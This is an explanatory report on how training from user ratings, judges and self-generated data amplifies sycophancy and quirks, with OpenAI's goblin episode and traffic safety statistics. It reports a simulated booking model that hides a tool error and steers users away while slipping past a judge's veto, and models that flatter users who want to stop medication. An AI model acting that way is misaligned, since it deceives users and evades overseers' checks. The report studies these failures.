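By the end of the therapy-talk training, the judge was vetoing nearly every conversation. The shorter post concludes from this that removing all the harmful answers may not be enough if users consistently rate slightly worse answers above slightly better ones. A filter that checks each answer separately can't detect that pattern. After training, the same judge could still block most of the therapy model's harmful replies before users saw them.

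The vetoes failed differently in booking-assistance and action-advice, where the judge often didn't detect the harm. In one conversation, a user wanted a pass for a film festival but worried that reading subtitles would be tiring. The booking tool returned an error. The untrained model mentioned a technical problem. The model trained on ratings alone invented dates and a price. The model trained with vetoes agreed that subtitles could be tiring and suggested watching a trailer first, without mentioning the error.

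The judge could see the error, and the researchers had told it that users couldn't and that hiding such errors was deceptive. The judge stopped the chatbot from lying about completed bookings but still let it steer users away from booking. A user would discover a false booking on arriving at the cinema, but might never learn why the chatbot had discouraged them from booking.

In ordinary self-training, a fault the judge never notices stays about as common as before, unless the judge has another reason to prefer it. Here, users' ratings reward the fault. Once the judge blocks lying, steering becomes the best remaining way to avoid a low rating, so training makes steering more common.

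### How far the simulation can be trusted

Williams and colleagues designed the simulated users to be exploitable, so the experiments can't show how common such manipulation would be in a real product. Unlike in the simulations, a real booking tool doesn't fail every time, and people who skip their medicine don't always feel wonderful. In action-advice, the model benefited because any harm came after the conversation had ended.

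The main model was also small and is now old, but size alone doesn't explain the result, because the same behaviour emerged in Google's Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters. A current judge would probably detect the steering about subtitles more often than GPT-4o-mini did. It might not prevent the gradual slide in therapy-talk, where GPT-4o-mini already detected most of the harmful conversations.

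There is also a good case for using ratings. They are free, they come from the people the product is meant to help, and OpenAI maintains that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. This is plausible even in the booking simulation, where the user who gave a low rating was right that something had gone wrong. But the tool was at fault, and training penalised the model for admitting the problem. Training also penalises the model when a user complains about a correct refusal, and a few hundred such complaints were enough to make Peng and colleagues' reward model worse at judging dangerous requests.

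A thumbs-down, like other complaints, is better at showing where a model failed than what it should have said. A thumbs-up is less useful for safety, because users also praise answers to requests that the model could have refused.

### What real users reward

Evidence from real ratings supported part of the simulation. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) examined more than 500,000 rated conversations with Anthropic's Claude, looking for ones that might lead users to form false beliefs, hand their moral judgments to the model, or let it make personal decisions for them. A chatbot might encourage a false belief, for example, by confirming that a user's colleagues are spying on them. Sycophantic agreement was the most common way Claude risked distorting users' beliefs.

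Conversations with a moderate or severe risk of any of these kinds got a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than the average conversation. Severe cases were rare. In a separate sample of 1.5 million ordinary conversations, 0.076% had a severe risk of distorted beliefs. The simulation suggests that rarity does not protect the affected users if the model can learn to recognise them during training.

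The ratings changed when people had seen the consequences. Some users sent a partner or relative a message that Claude had drafted, then came back to say they regretted it. Conversations with signs that a user had acted against their own values got far fewer thumbs-up ratings than average. But users who had come to believe something false still rated the conversation more highly than average. Asking for ratings later, as OpenAI's promise about long-term satisfaction implies, would help with the first group but do little for the second, since someone like the user with the tablets could remain satisfied for weeks.

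These ratings apply to whole conversations, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a franker answer. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) made that comparison in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. In one experiment, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic chatbot or one willing to disagree. Those who talked to the sycophantic one became about 25% more convinced that they were right and about 10% less willing to apologise or make amends. Across this and two related experiments, with 2,405 participants in all, people also rated the sycophantic answers as better, trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again.

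Other research suggests that the preference is weaker and less uniform than this implies. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta (2026) examined three sets of human choices between answers. One came from Chatbot Arena, a public site where users vote for the better of two replies. There, the winning answer was more agreeable than the losing one in 28.4% of cases and less agreeable in 19.8%, with no difference in the rest. Much of this preference was reasonable, because the user was right and the agreeable answer confirmed it.

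The gap was much larger in some cases that matter for safety. It rose to 23.4 points when a user made a moral or interpersonal claim that the researchers' grader judged invalid, and it was twice as large for high-stakes conversations as for low-stakes ones (16.3 against 7.8). But in Community Alignment, a dataset built to study differences in values across five countries, annotators slightly preferred the less agreeable answer to invalid moral claims, by 2.3 points. The direction of the reward can therefore depend on who rates the answers and what the developer asks them to judge.

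### Sycophancy without thumbs

Models trained without users' ratings would still be sycophantic. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested three families of open models after each stage of training. After supervised fine-tuning, the models' sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of what they would be after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points.

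For OLMo 3, the increases were between 2 and 4 points, much smaller than the rise after DPO in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, so the result depends heavily on the test. Yang and colleagues also studied standard preference datasets, whose labels didn't come from a company's own users pressing thumbs buttons. Their results don't rule out OpenAI's explanation of what happened to GPT-4o, but they mean that a developer should look for flattery in the example answers as well as the ratings.

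Rewards from an AI judge can cause the same problem. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small Llama model with a judge that rewarded values chosen as likely to favour agreement, such as empathy or social harmony. After 1,000 steps, the model agreed inappropriately 2.95 percentage points more often than when the judge's instructions played those values down.

Personal information had a larger effect, without any training. Across 14 models, putting a matching profile of the user directly before their message raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 points. OpenAI's response to the GPT-4o episode included more personalization, and this finding complicates that approach. Letting people choose a blunter personality may well reduce flattery, but telling the model more about them could increase it. OpenAI had seen cases in which ChatGPT's memory made sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence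 that this happened broadly.

Developers can also include a sycophancy score in the reward, as OpenAI did for GPT-5. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) describes a reward model that scores answers on separate criteria, each with a visible weight. The researchers fitted the weights to choices made by a Gemma model that was following Claude's constitution. The constitution discourages sycophancy, but its fitted weight was positive, so the reward model would have rewarded sycophantic answers.

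Because the weight was visible, the researchers could turn it into a penalty. In three models, the penalty made feedback on a piece of writing depend less on whether the user had said they liked it. The improvement extended to kinds of text left out of the training, although the user's opinion still had some influence. The method works only for faults a developer has thought to list, and before April 2025 OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy.

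## Do feedback loops amplify a model's quirks?

A reward can strengthen a habit that nobody thought to test for, and reusing the model's answers as training data can then spread it. In the best-documented case, which was harmless, OpenAI's GPT-5 models mentioned goblins more and more often from late 2025, and the company traced the habit to a reward for playful writing. The same process could spread a tendency to agree with people who want to stop taking their medicine, which would be much harder to count than mentions of goblins.

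### How the goblins got in

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the investigation to November 2025, when users complained that the new GPT-5.1 was oddly overfamiliar. The company checked the model for verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins and gremlins asked colleagues to include those words. It found that use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch and use of "gremlin" by 52%, but nobody considered the increases especially alarming.

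The rise was bigger with GPT-5.4, and most of it came from "Nerdy", a personality that ChatGPT users could choose. Its instructions told the model to be playful and undercut pretension. Nerdy produced 2.5% of all ChatGPT responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin", so the word appeared about 78 times as often per response with this personality as without it.

Those instructions explain a playful tone, but not why the model kept choosing goblins. OpenAI compared answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" that the model wrote during reinforcement learning with its other answers to the same task. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style tended to score the creature answers higher in 76.2% of the datasets audited. That figure measures how consistent the preference was across datasets, but not how strong it was.

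OpenAI applied this reward only when the Nerdy instructions were in the prompt, but mentions also rose by nearly the same proportion in answers without those instructions. For example, if the rate with Nerdy doubled from 4% to 8%, the rate elsewhere might double from 0.05% to 0.1%. The second increase is tiny, but it affects the 97.5% of responses written without the Nerdy instructions.

The company describes a loop with five steps:

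1. Training rewards a playful style.
2. Some of the rewarded answers contain a distinctive word.
3. The model uses that word more often in its rollouts.
4. Developers reuse some of those rollouts for SFT.
5. The model becomes more likely still to produce the word.

The evidence is good for the first three steps but weaker for the fourth. OpenAI searched the SFT data for GPT-5.5 and found many examples containing goblins, gremlins and other creatures. GPT-5.5 never had the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 had. This is consistent with the loop, but OpenAI does not report training a second GPT-5.5 without the creature examples, so it is unclear how much of the increase came from them.

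OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and mentions in GPT-5.4 Thinking dropped. It also removed the faulty reward and filtered creature words from the training data. These repairs came too late for GPT-5.5, which was already in training when OpenAI found the cause, so the company gave Codex, its coding tool, an instruction instead. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reproduces the instruction, which forbids talk of goblins, pigeons and other creatures "unless it is absolutely and unambiguously relevant to the user's query".

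### A small preference, repeated

The odds rule for self-training shows how little preference such a loop needs. Suppose 1% of a model's answers contain a tic, and the selection accepts them 1.2 times as often as answers without it. If the next model copies the accepted answers exactly, each round multiplies the tic's odds by 1.2, and its share $p_n$ after $n$ rounds satisfies

$$\frac{p_n}{1 - p_n} = \frac{0.01}{0.99} \times 1.2^{\,n}$$

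Ten rounds multiply the odds by 6.2 and raise the share to about 5.9%. The share reaches 28% after 20 rounds and 71% after 30.

The first round only raises the tic's rate from 1% to 1.2%. A tester who compares each version with the one before would probably see nothing wrong in any of the ten rounds. They would be much more likely to catch the change by comparing the newest version with one from several rounds earlier.

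*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (2024) proves more generally that a model repeatedly retrained on its own selected samples comes to produce whatever the selection rewards most, and the variation in reward disappears. This helps if the reward matches what the developer wanted, but the model will also learn any quirks the reward favours, such as mentioning goblins.

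If selection does not favour a trait, the rule predicts no growth, so a loop that only copies should leave the trait roughly unchanged.

### Copying a trait for several rounds

Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, tested this on a range of traits. (An operation is idempotent if repeating it changes nothing further.) They chose seven:

- sycophancy
- misalignment, which here meant giving risky financial advice
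- hopelessness
- misanthropy
- "lucky", a superstitious optimism
- "bliss", a mystical and effusive tone
- pessimism about the shares of the chipmaker NVIDIA

The researchers implanted a trait by fine-tuning a model on a small set of examples. This model then answered everyday questions about work, health and personal decisions. They used supervised fine-tuning to train the next model on those answers, had it write new ones, and repeated the process. Each round started from a fresh copy of the original model, so only the text could carry the trait forward.

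GPT-4o-mini scored each model's answers to 12 questions on how strongly they showed the trait, from 1 to 100. Write $s(M_0)$ for the average score of the model with the implanted trait and $s(M_j)$ for the score after $j$ more rounds. A run counted as amplification if, in the fourth round or later,

$$s(M_j) - s(M_0) \ge 15$$

Most traits held steady or faded. But the lucky trait grew when the researchers implanted it with 24 examples and collected 30 or 40 answers per round. When they used 26 examples, it had almost vanished by the sixth round. The bliss trait stayed roughly constant with 250 or 1,000 answers per round, and in one series it lasted at least 20 rounds without growing.

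They also had models write free-form documents instead of chat answers, to imitate how model-written text gets into pretraining data. Only 12 of these 270 runs showed amplification.

### How much of the growth was chance?

The researchers then took cases of amplification under SFT and repeated them with new random seeds, which changed the random choices made in sampling and training. Amplification recurred in 43 of 170 attempts when they kept the model with the implanted trait and repeated only the later rounds, but in only one of 170 when they also implanted the trait again.

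The second result probably makes amplification look rarer than it is. In the hopelessness runs, two extra examples could determine whether the model acquired the trait. Many of the repeated attempts therefore began with a model that barely had the trait, so the later rounds had little to amplify.

Chance can account for much of the rest. Suppose each answer either shows the trait or doesn't, and each model shows the trait exactly as often as its training set does. If a model shows the trait half the time and writes 30 answers, the share of those answers with the trait will typically differ from half by 9 percentage points. The next model copies that share, so the errors accumulate. After six rounds, the typical drift is about 21 points in either direction. With 1,000 answers per round, it is about 4 points.

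This matches most of what Roe and colleagues found: occasional growth with small datasets, little change with large ones, and poor replication. It doesn't explain the result for hopelessness, which grew again in 20 of 30 attempts when they kept the same implanted model, so something in that model must have made growth more likely.

Their definition is also less suited to detecting rare quirks. A model that went from mentioning goblins in 1% of its answers to 6% could easily fall short of the 15-point threshold, especially on 12 questions. OpenAI noticed its problem by counting a word across real traffic, which is a far more sensitive test. The "mostly idempotent" result therefore applies to traits that affect a whole answer, and is weaker evidence about rare verbal tics.

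### Training the latest model to be more like itself

DPO gave a different result. In each round, the researchers paired answers from the latest model, labelled as better, with answers from the original model, labelled as worse, and trained the latest model further on these pairs. This imitates a company that keeps updating its chatbot while users keep preferring the newest version.

The lucky and bliss traits grew strongly, reaching an extreme in some runs. Misanthropy grew moderately and misalignment only slightly. The lucky trait grew across many settings, so its growth was much less fragile than under SFT.

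When each round of DPO restarted from the original model, the traits mostly stopped growing. The one exception used a large dataset for each round and a learning rate that did not decay, and even there the traits stopped growing after the second round.

A simplified calculation shows why the starting point matters so much. Let $G_j$ be the gap between the model in round $j$ and the original, measured as the difference in the logarithm of the trait's odds. The training pairs contrast the latest model with the original, so they reflect the gap $G_{j-1}$. Suppose one round of DPO moves the model by a fraction $k$ of that gap. If training continues from the latest model, the movement adds to the gap that is already there:

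$$G_j = G_{j-1} + kG_{j-1} = (1 + k)\,G_{j-1}$$

If training restarts from the original model, the old gap is gone and only the new movement remains:

$$G_j = kG_{j-1}$$

Suppose $k = 0.5$ and the trait appears in 1% of the original model's answers and 2% of the first trained model's. Five more rounds of continued training would raise it to 68%, while five rounds with restarts would bring it back to almost exactly 1%. Real training doesn't have a constant $k$, and restarting would not prevent growth if a round were strong enough to push $k$ above 1. This may have happened briefly in the exceptional setting.

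Roe and colleagues attribute the amplification to continual training, but their other results suggest that continuing from the latest model isn't enough alone. They found no significant growth when they repeatedly trained one model on its own documents without restarting. Restarting also made little difference to hopelessness under SFT. The traits grew reliably when continued training was combined with preference pairs that consistently favoured the same direction.

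Amplification was also reliable when the rejected answers came from the model two rounds back instead of the original model. A company that compares only its recent versions could therefore get the same effect.

Restarting from the original checkpoint is a practical safeguard if the developer has saved it. The developer trains that checkpoint on the new conversations instead of training the deployed model further. This takes more computing time, because the developer has to repeat any training that the new data can't replace. It also doesn't help if the quirk is common in the new data or if the reward favours it in every run.

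### Does a stronger trait spoil the model?

In most of the SFT cases, trait growth was noticeable because the model's answers became incoherent. As the lucky model approached the maximum trait score, its answers turned into strings of emojis. Hopeless models repeated apologies or claims that they had tried everything. Roe and colleagues regard this loss of coherence as a natural defence, because nobody would release such a model.

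DPO weakened that defence. GPT-4o-mini still rated the amplified models as highly coherent in most of the lucky runs. But in the DPO case the researchers examined closely, average sentence length had fallen sharply by the fourth round. One bliss model told a panicking user, in a long run of very short sentences, that they were the shore and not the storm. A developer who relied on the judge's coherence score might have missed the problem, though anyone reading a few answers would have noticed it.

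Sycophancy under SFT is more worrying because it can grow without broken prose to warn anyone. A few of these runs amplified sycophancy and stayed fluent, although the praise became formulaic. The models applauded users who planned to stop taking medication or to replace surgery with essential oils, which is the same failure as in the blood-pressure example. The effect was not reliable, as sycophancy grew again in only 5 of 40 repeated attempts.

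### What the original model already leans towards

Research on how languages evolve offers an explanation for why copied traits fade. In iterated learning, each learner picks up a language or a rule from examples that the previous learner produced. A Bayesian learner begins with a prior, $P_0(h)$, which says how plausible it finds each hypothesis $h$ before seeing anything. After seeing data $d$, its belief is

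$$P(h \mid d) \propto P(d \mid h)\,P_0(h)$$

The outcome depends on how each learner uses this belief. If each learner picks a hypothesis at random, in proportion to its probability, the chain drifts back to the prior whatever the first examples were. *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning* (2024) describes this result, which researchers have used to infer people's priors. In that case, a trait implanted with two dozen examples would fade unless the original model already tended toward it.

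If each learner instead picks the single most probable hypothesis, a slight preference can turn into a certainty. Ren, Guo and colleagues (2024) proved in *Bias Amplification in Language Model Evolution* that such a chain settles on a hypothesis that the prior favours, and that a selection step between rounds limits the options by removing hypotheses that fail it.

In one of their tests, a model invented acronyms, using its own earlier ones as examples in the prompt. At the start, 4 of 20 acronyms (20%) were common English words. After repeated rounds, 93.5% were. When the researchers kept only uncommon acronyms as examples for the next round, the final share was 25%. Repeated rounds amplified the model's preference for familiar words, but filtering against that preference limited the effect.

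This test didn't change the model's weights. In one that did, Ren and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B with several rounds of DPO, using an LLM judge to choose the more helpful answers. The model's answers kept getting longer. Telling the judge to prefer concise answers slowed this growth without much loss of helpfulness, though an overly strict instruction made the model less helpful. LLM judges are known to favour long answers, so the growth may have come more from the judge's bias than from the model's prior.

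The difference between drawing at random and taking the most probable option may also explain a result that seems to contradict Roe and colleagues. In *Bias Amplification*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned GPT-2, a small model from 2019, on 1,518 American news articles, split equally between left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning outlets. The model then rewrote the articles in blocks, and the researchers trained the next generation on the rewritten articles. A classifier labelled 53.7% of the first generation's articles as right-leaning. That share rose to 67.6% by the sixth generation, then levelled off.

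In this experiment, GPT-2 always generated the most probable next token. A model that slightly prefers one framing will then use it every time, so its successor learns from text without the alternative. Sampling tokens according to their probabilities would have kept some of the alternatives.

The articles also became repetitive and incoherent over the generations. A classifier trained on real journalism may misclassify such text, so the exact percentages are somewhat uncertain. However, Wang and colleagues found that the political shift and the loss of quality were largely separate. Of the 9,216 neurons they examined, 3,243 had weights that changed in step with the bias and 1,033 had weights that changed in step with quality. The two groups shared 389 neurons, close to the roughly 364 expected by chance.

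### Model collapse, and how much original data prevents it

The loss of quality in GPT-2 is an example of model collapse, in which models trained on their own output lose rare kinds of text and then become repetitive or incoherent. Sampling alone can start this. If a kind of answer makes up 1% of a model's output, the next training set of 100 answers has a 37% chance of containing none. The next model may then stop producing it, and later models would have no examples of it to learn from.

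Restarting from the original weights does not prevent collapse, because the text carries the loss forward. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, restarted Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B from the same base in each of ten rounds and measured how systematically sentence structure reflected meaning. Without any filter, this score rose to 0.47 by the third round and then fell to 0.31 by the tenth. Selection can protect a property as well as distort one. The score was sustained by keeping the 70% of passages that best conveyed their content, according to a larger model, but not by keeping a random 70%.

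*Break Step* (Liu and Han, 2026) found a more mundane cause of some collapses in how vLLM, a popular program for running language models, handles random seeds. If a developer gives a batch of requests one fixed seed, every request receives the same random draws, which favour certain words at certain positions whatever the prompt. If the next round reuses the seed, the draws favour the same words again, in a model that has just trained on them.

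For one small model, StableLM-2-1.6B, reusing the same random seed reduced the share of distinct four-word sequences from 98% to 15% in three rounds, while changing the seed each round kept it at 95%. In several runs with a reused seed, a single phrase appeared in at least 99% of the texts. The repeated random draws had favoured the same arbitrary outputs each round, and restarting from the base weights every round didn't help. Giving each request its own seed stopped the rapid loss of diversity, although three of the eight models tested still became incoherent.

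The usual remedy for collapse is to keep real data in every training set. According to the theoretical work that Liu and Han review, errors then stay within bounds instead of growing with each round. In the GPT-2 experiment, replacing part of the synthetic text with 10% of the real articles prevented the collapse. After ten generations, 41.9% of articles were right-leaning.

The same remedy did not stop the bias in another version of the experiment. When Wang and colleagues started with only centrist articles, the share of centrist output rose from 72.9% to 88.2%, even with 10% real data. The real articles preserved the quality of the text, but they had the same slant as the model.

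Even unbiased original data may not be enough if the selection favours a trait. The tic in the earlier example starts at 1% and is 1.2 times as likely to pass the selection. Suppose a fixed part of every training set is original conversations, in which the tic stays at 1%.

| Original conversations in each round | Tic after ten rounds | Tic in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.9% | 100% |
| 10% | 3.5% | 41% |
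| 20% | 2.3% | 4% |

With 10% original data, the selected part still grows faster than the original part can dilute it. The two effects balance at one sixth original data, because the model-written share is then five sixths, which exactly cancels the 1.2-fold advantage. A stronger preference would need more original data. These thresholds are only illustrative because they assume exact copying, but they show why a fixed rule such as "keep 10%" can prevent collapse but fail when a reward selects the answers.

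### Loops through a judge or through users

A model can also come to overrate its own work without any retraining. *Pride and Prejudice* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) tested six models that repeatedly criticised and rewrote their answers, with a rewrite accepted only when the model gave it a higher score. The study compared the models' scores with human ratings or automatic measures of quality. On translations from Yoruba, ten rounds raised GPT-4's overestimate from 8.1 to 14.6 points on a 25-point scale, while a human rater found no measurable improvement.

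The acceptance rule helps to explain this, since it also lets through rewrites whose mistakes the model doesn't recognise. Xu and colleagues found that larger model size and accurate external feedback reduced the bias. If a developer trained on the final rewrites, the next model would learn from highly scored examples that contain those mistakes. Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026) found in *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* that models carry errors and turns of phrase from their earlier answers into later ones, so habits can build up within ordinary chats too.

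Users can form another part of the loop. A chatbot learns opinions from its users, repeats them to other users, and later trains on conversations that it has influenced. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, modelled this with one chatbot and $N-1$ users, all trying to estimate the same unknown quantity. The chatbot gives each user's opinion a weight $\lambda_1$, and each user gives the chatbot's a weight $\lambda_2$. The group is certain to miss the truth in the long run if

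$$(N-1)\,\lambda_1\lambda_2 > 1$$

The users treat the chatbot as independent evidence, although its opinion partly consists of their own. They count the same evidence again each time round the loop, and above this threshold the repeated evidence grows faster than the new evidence. With 100 users, both weights need only be slightly over 0.1 to cross the threshold. People may well give less weight to a large crowd than to a few friends, though, so the threshold can still matter for a chatbot with millions of users.

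The real-world evidence for this is tentative. Qiu and colleagues studied messages about morality, politics and religion in WildChat. The range of ideas in users' messages turned downward at each of the three model updates they could test. Over the whole period, however, it fell among GPT-4 users and rose among GPT-3.5 users. When they followed individual heavy users, the main measure still fell after updates, but not by a statistically significant amount. They call the evidence preliminary and say they aren't sure why the drops occurred. An update changes a chatbot in many ways, so these results don't isolate the effect of training on users' opinions.

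### From small experiments to a large product

OpenAI's goblins and the results from Roe and colleagues are consistent if we distinguish copying from selection. The SFT and document experiments passed on whatever the last model wrote, without selecting answers for the trait, and the traits mostly held steady or faded. The trait grew both when the Nerdy reward favoured creature words round after round and when the DPO pairs favoured whatever distinguished the latest model from the original. The GPT-2 experiment had no judge, but always taking the most probable words favoured the majority framing in a similar way.

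These experiments are small, so they provide limited evidence about commercial models. Roe and colleagues used models with up to 70 billion parameters, but their datasets were small, their prompts were single questions, and they trained only a small add-on instead of all the weights. A company trains on far more data, including conversations from many sources, and uses several rewards at once. It may also use answers from related models, which could pass on a trait through subliminal learning. None of the experiments shows how often a quirk would spread under those conditions.

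Amplification by chance should be less likely at larger scale, because accidental drift shrinks as the number of answers grows. A trait that grew by chance with 30 answers per round would probably stay about the same with a million.

A weak preference also has a more dependable effect when more answers are selected. Suppose again that 1% of answers contain a tic and that the selection favours it 1.2 to 1. Among 100 selected answers, the expected number with the tic rises from 1 to 1.2, an increase that is usually smaller than the random variation. Among a million, it rises from 10,000 to about 11,980, and chance alone would rarely change the number by more than 200 or 300. At that scale, a preference too weak for a small experiment to detect would push the model in the same direction in almost every round.

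## Do harmful answers become rarer in actual use?

A developer has to grade answers from real traffic to measure how often a chatbot's users get harmful ones, because tests before release can't show this. The measurement also has to be repeated with each new version. OpenAI has published several sets of figures from real traffic since October 2025, and they don't all show the same trend.

### The update for people in distress

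OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes an update to ChatGPT's default model, GPT-5 Instant. The update was meant to improve answers to users who show signs of psychosis or mania, talk about suicide or self-harm, or become emotionally reliant on the chatbot.

More than 170 clinicians helped OpenAI by writing ideal responses to mental-health prompts, rating answers or advising on the approach. OpenAI also wrote detailed guides to good and bad answers, which it calls taxonomies, and used them to teach and grade the model. In one example, a frightened user believes that passing aircraft are stealing their thoughts. The model's reply includes a statement that no aircraft can do this, ways to calm down, and a question about whether they would talk to a professional or someone they trust.

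The table gives OpenAI's estimates. An answer counts as unsatisfactory if it doesn't fully comply with the taxonomies.

| | Psychosis or mania | Suicide or self-harm | Emotional reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly users with possible signs | 0.07% | 0.15% | 0.15% |
| Messages with possible signs | 0.01% | 0.05% | 0.03% |
| Fall in unsatisfactory answers in real traffic | 65% | 65% | about 80% |
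| Fall on hard cases, graded by clinicians | 39% | 52% | 42% |
| Satisfactory answers on hard cases, graded by software | 27% → 92% | 77% → 91% | 50% → 97% |

Unsatisfactory answers fell sharply in real traffic, but OpenAI didn't publish the underlying rates. A 65% fall could mean that the share of unsatisfactory answers to these users went from 20% to 7%, or from 2% to 0.7%.

The clinicians' grades are a useful check, because OpenAI wrote the taxonomies, trained the model with them and built the automated graders. The clinicians found smaller falls in bad answers, but they compared the new model with GPT-4o, while the other figures compare it with the August version of GPT-5. Whether an answer counts as bad also depends partly on who grades it, since clinicians who graded the same answer agreed 71% to 77% of the time, and random guesses would agree about half the time.

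### Why progress on hard cases can mislead

OpenAI built its hard tests around conversations that its existing models handled badly, and it warns that error rates on them don't represent average traffic. Choosing cases this way also makes a new model look better. Suppose two models each fail on a random 1% of prompts. If a tester collects 1,000 prompts on which the older model failed, that model passes none of them and the newer one passes about 99%, although the two are equally safe. Real models share many weaknesses, so the effect is smaller in practice. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), older models do worse than Astra on a set of jailbreaks. OpenAI expected this because it had designed the prompts to defeat earlier models.

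The scores don't keep rising after the easy improvements are made. On hard self-harm cases, OpenAI reports that scores for its Instant models rose from 0.836 for GPT-5.1 to 0.936 for GPT-5.2, then fell to 0.884 for GPT-5.3 and 0.878 for GPT-5.5.

Results on hard cases can also differ from results in real traffic. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) reports that GPT-5.1 Thinking did slightly worse than its predecessor on hard cases of emotional reliance, but clearly better in live traffic. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the card for its August 2026 update, reports that the share of unsafe replies rose from 3.3% to 9.9% in long conversations with simulated users who try to draw out bad answers about self-harm. Yet OpenAI saw no increase in bad answers when it tried the model on real users, and said it would investigate the difference.

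Neither hard cases nor a sample of traffic is the right measure for every purpose. Hard cases show what the model does when a conversation goes badly wrong, and such conversations may be too rare to appear in a small sample of traffic.

### How many conversations it takes

Suppose one conversation in 1,000 contains a harmful answer. A sample of 10,000 conversations should then include about 10 of them. The standard deviation of that count is about $\sqrt{10}$, or 3.2, so about 95% of samples will include between 4 and 16. The count could easily fall from 13 to 7 between two versions of a model without any real improvement.

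If $p_1$ is the old rate of harmful answers and $p_2$ the new one, the number of conversations needed from each model is roughly

$$n = (1.96 + 0.84)^2 \; \frac{p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

With a 5% risk of a false alarm (z = 1.96) and an 80% chance of detecting a real change (z = 0.84), a developer needs about 47,000 conversations per model to detect a fall in harmful answers from 0.1% to 0.05%. For rare events, detecting a fall by half takes about $47/p_1$ conversations per model, where $p_1$ is the starting rate. At 5 harmful answers per 100,000, the developer would need about 940,000. OpenAI attached low confidence to most of its early traffic figures for GPT-5.1 because they came from small A/B tests.

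A larger sample doesn't correct a detector's mistakes. OpenAI estimates that 0.01% of messages, or 100 in a million, show possible signs of psychosis or mania. Suppose a detector finds 90 of these and wrongly flags 0.1% of the other messages. It flags about 1,090 messages, of which about 1,000 are mistakes. If an engineer halves the rate of false flags, the total drops to about 590, and the problem seems to have shrunk by 46% although the users and the model haven't changed. OpenAI acknowledges that it has to accept some false alarms to find enough of the real cases, and that small differences in measurement can change its estimates a lot.

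### Four versions, measured the same way

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI provide the best comparison over time in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They applied the same automated graders to about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. The table shows how many answers per 100,000 from the Thinking version of each model broke OpenAI's rules.

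| | GPT-5 | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 35.2 | 19.7 | 24.9 | 15.9 |
| Help with non-violent wrongdoing | 31.0 | 23.6 | 13.2 | 11.4 |
| Self-harm | 5.6 | 5.5 | 5.0 | 3.7 |
| Graphic violence | 7.7 | 11.3 | 11.4 | 13.7 |
| Harassment | 32.0 | 70.4 | 56.0 | 63.4 |
| Hate | 11.4 | 38.0 | 17.8 | 39.0 |
| Sexual content | 69.4 | 53.0 | 88.7 | 110.2 |
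| Sexual content involving minors | 2.4 | 9.4 | 7.2 | 12.3 |
| Extremism | 0.1 | 2.0 | 0.8 | 4.6 |

From GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, the rate of answers that helped with wrongdoing fell by more than half, but six of the nine rates rose, and the rate for harassment roughly doubled. The fall in the self-harm rate may be due to chance, because it rests on only about 11 bad answers in about 200,000 GPT-5 conversations and 26 in about 700,000 GPT-5.4 conversations.

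Answers that encouraged emotional reliance also rose, from 12.6 per 100,000 with GPT-5.2 to 32.1 with GPT-5.4. The gains from OpenAI's October update were in the Instant model, so this rise doesn't mean that OpenAI lost them. It does show that gains in one model don't guarantee lower rates in another from the same company.

All these rates are low. Even the highest, for sexual content, is about one answer in 900. They cover only part of ChatGPT's traffic, because the researchers left out temporary chats, business accounts, conversations with attached files and users who don't allow training on their data. The agreeable answer about the blood-pressure tablets fits none of the nine categories. OpenAI does test factual accuracy on medical, legal and financial questions, and the August version of GPT-5.6 Sol made about 60% fewer errors on them than GPT-5.5 Instant, but these questions were again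 selected for being difficult.

### Replaying old conversations with a new model

Williams and colleagues measured these rates to check a method for predicting them. The method is to take real conversations with the current model, remove the last answer from each, have the new model write a replacement, and grade the replacements. Because both models respond to the same conversations, a change in what users ask about can't be mistaken for a change in the model.

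The method also makes tests harder to recognise. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to tell tests from real use, it classed at least 98.9% of records from each group of traditional tests as tests, compared with about 5% of real conversations and about 5% of replayed ones.

Of the 13 rates that rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5, replaying conversations predicted the direction correctly for 12. OpenAI's hard tests did so for 7, about as many as expected by chance. For example, the share of unsafe answers to hard prompts about violent wrongdoing rose from 1.8% with GPT-5 to 4.1% with GPT-5.1, while the rate in real traffic fell from 35.2 to 19.7 per 100,000.

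Replaying predicted the exact rates less well. Across all 20 kinds of misbehaviour tracked for GPT-5.4, it did no better than assuming that nothing would change. Its worst error was for using the web browser as a calculator while appearing to search, which was 21 times as common as predicted. The researchers blame most of the large errors on differences between the replay software and the real product.

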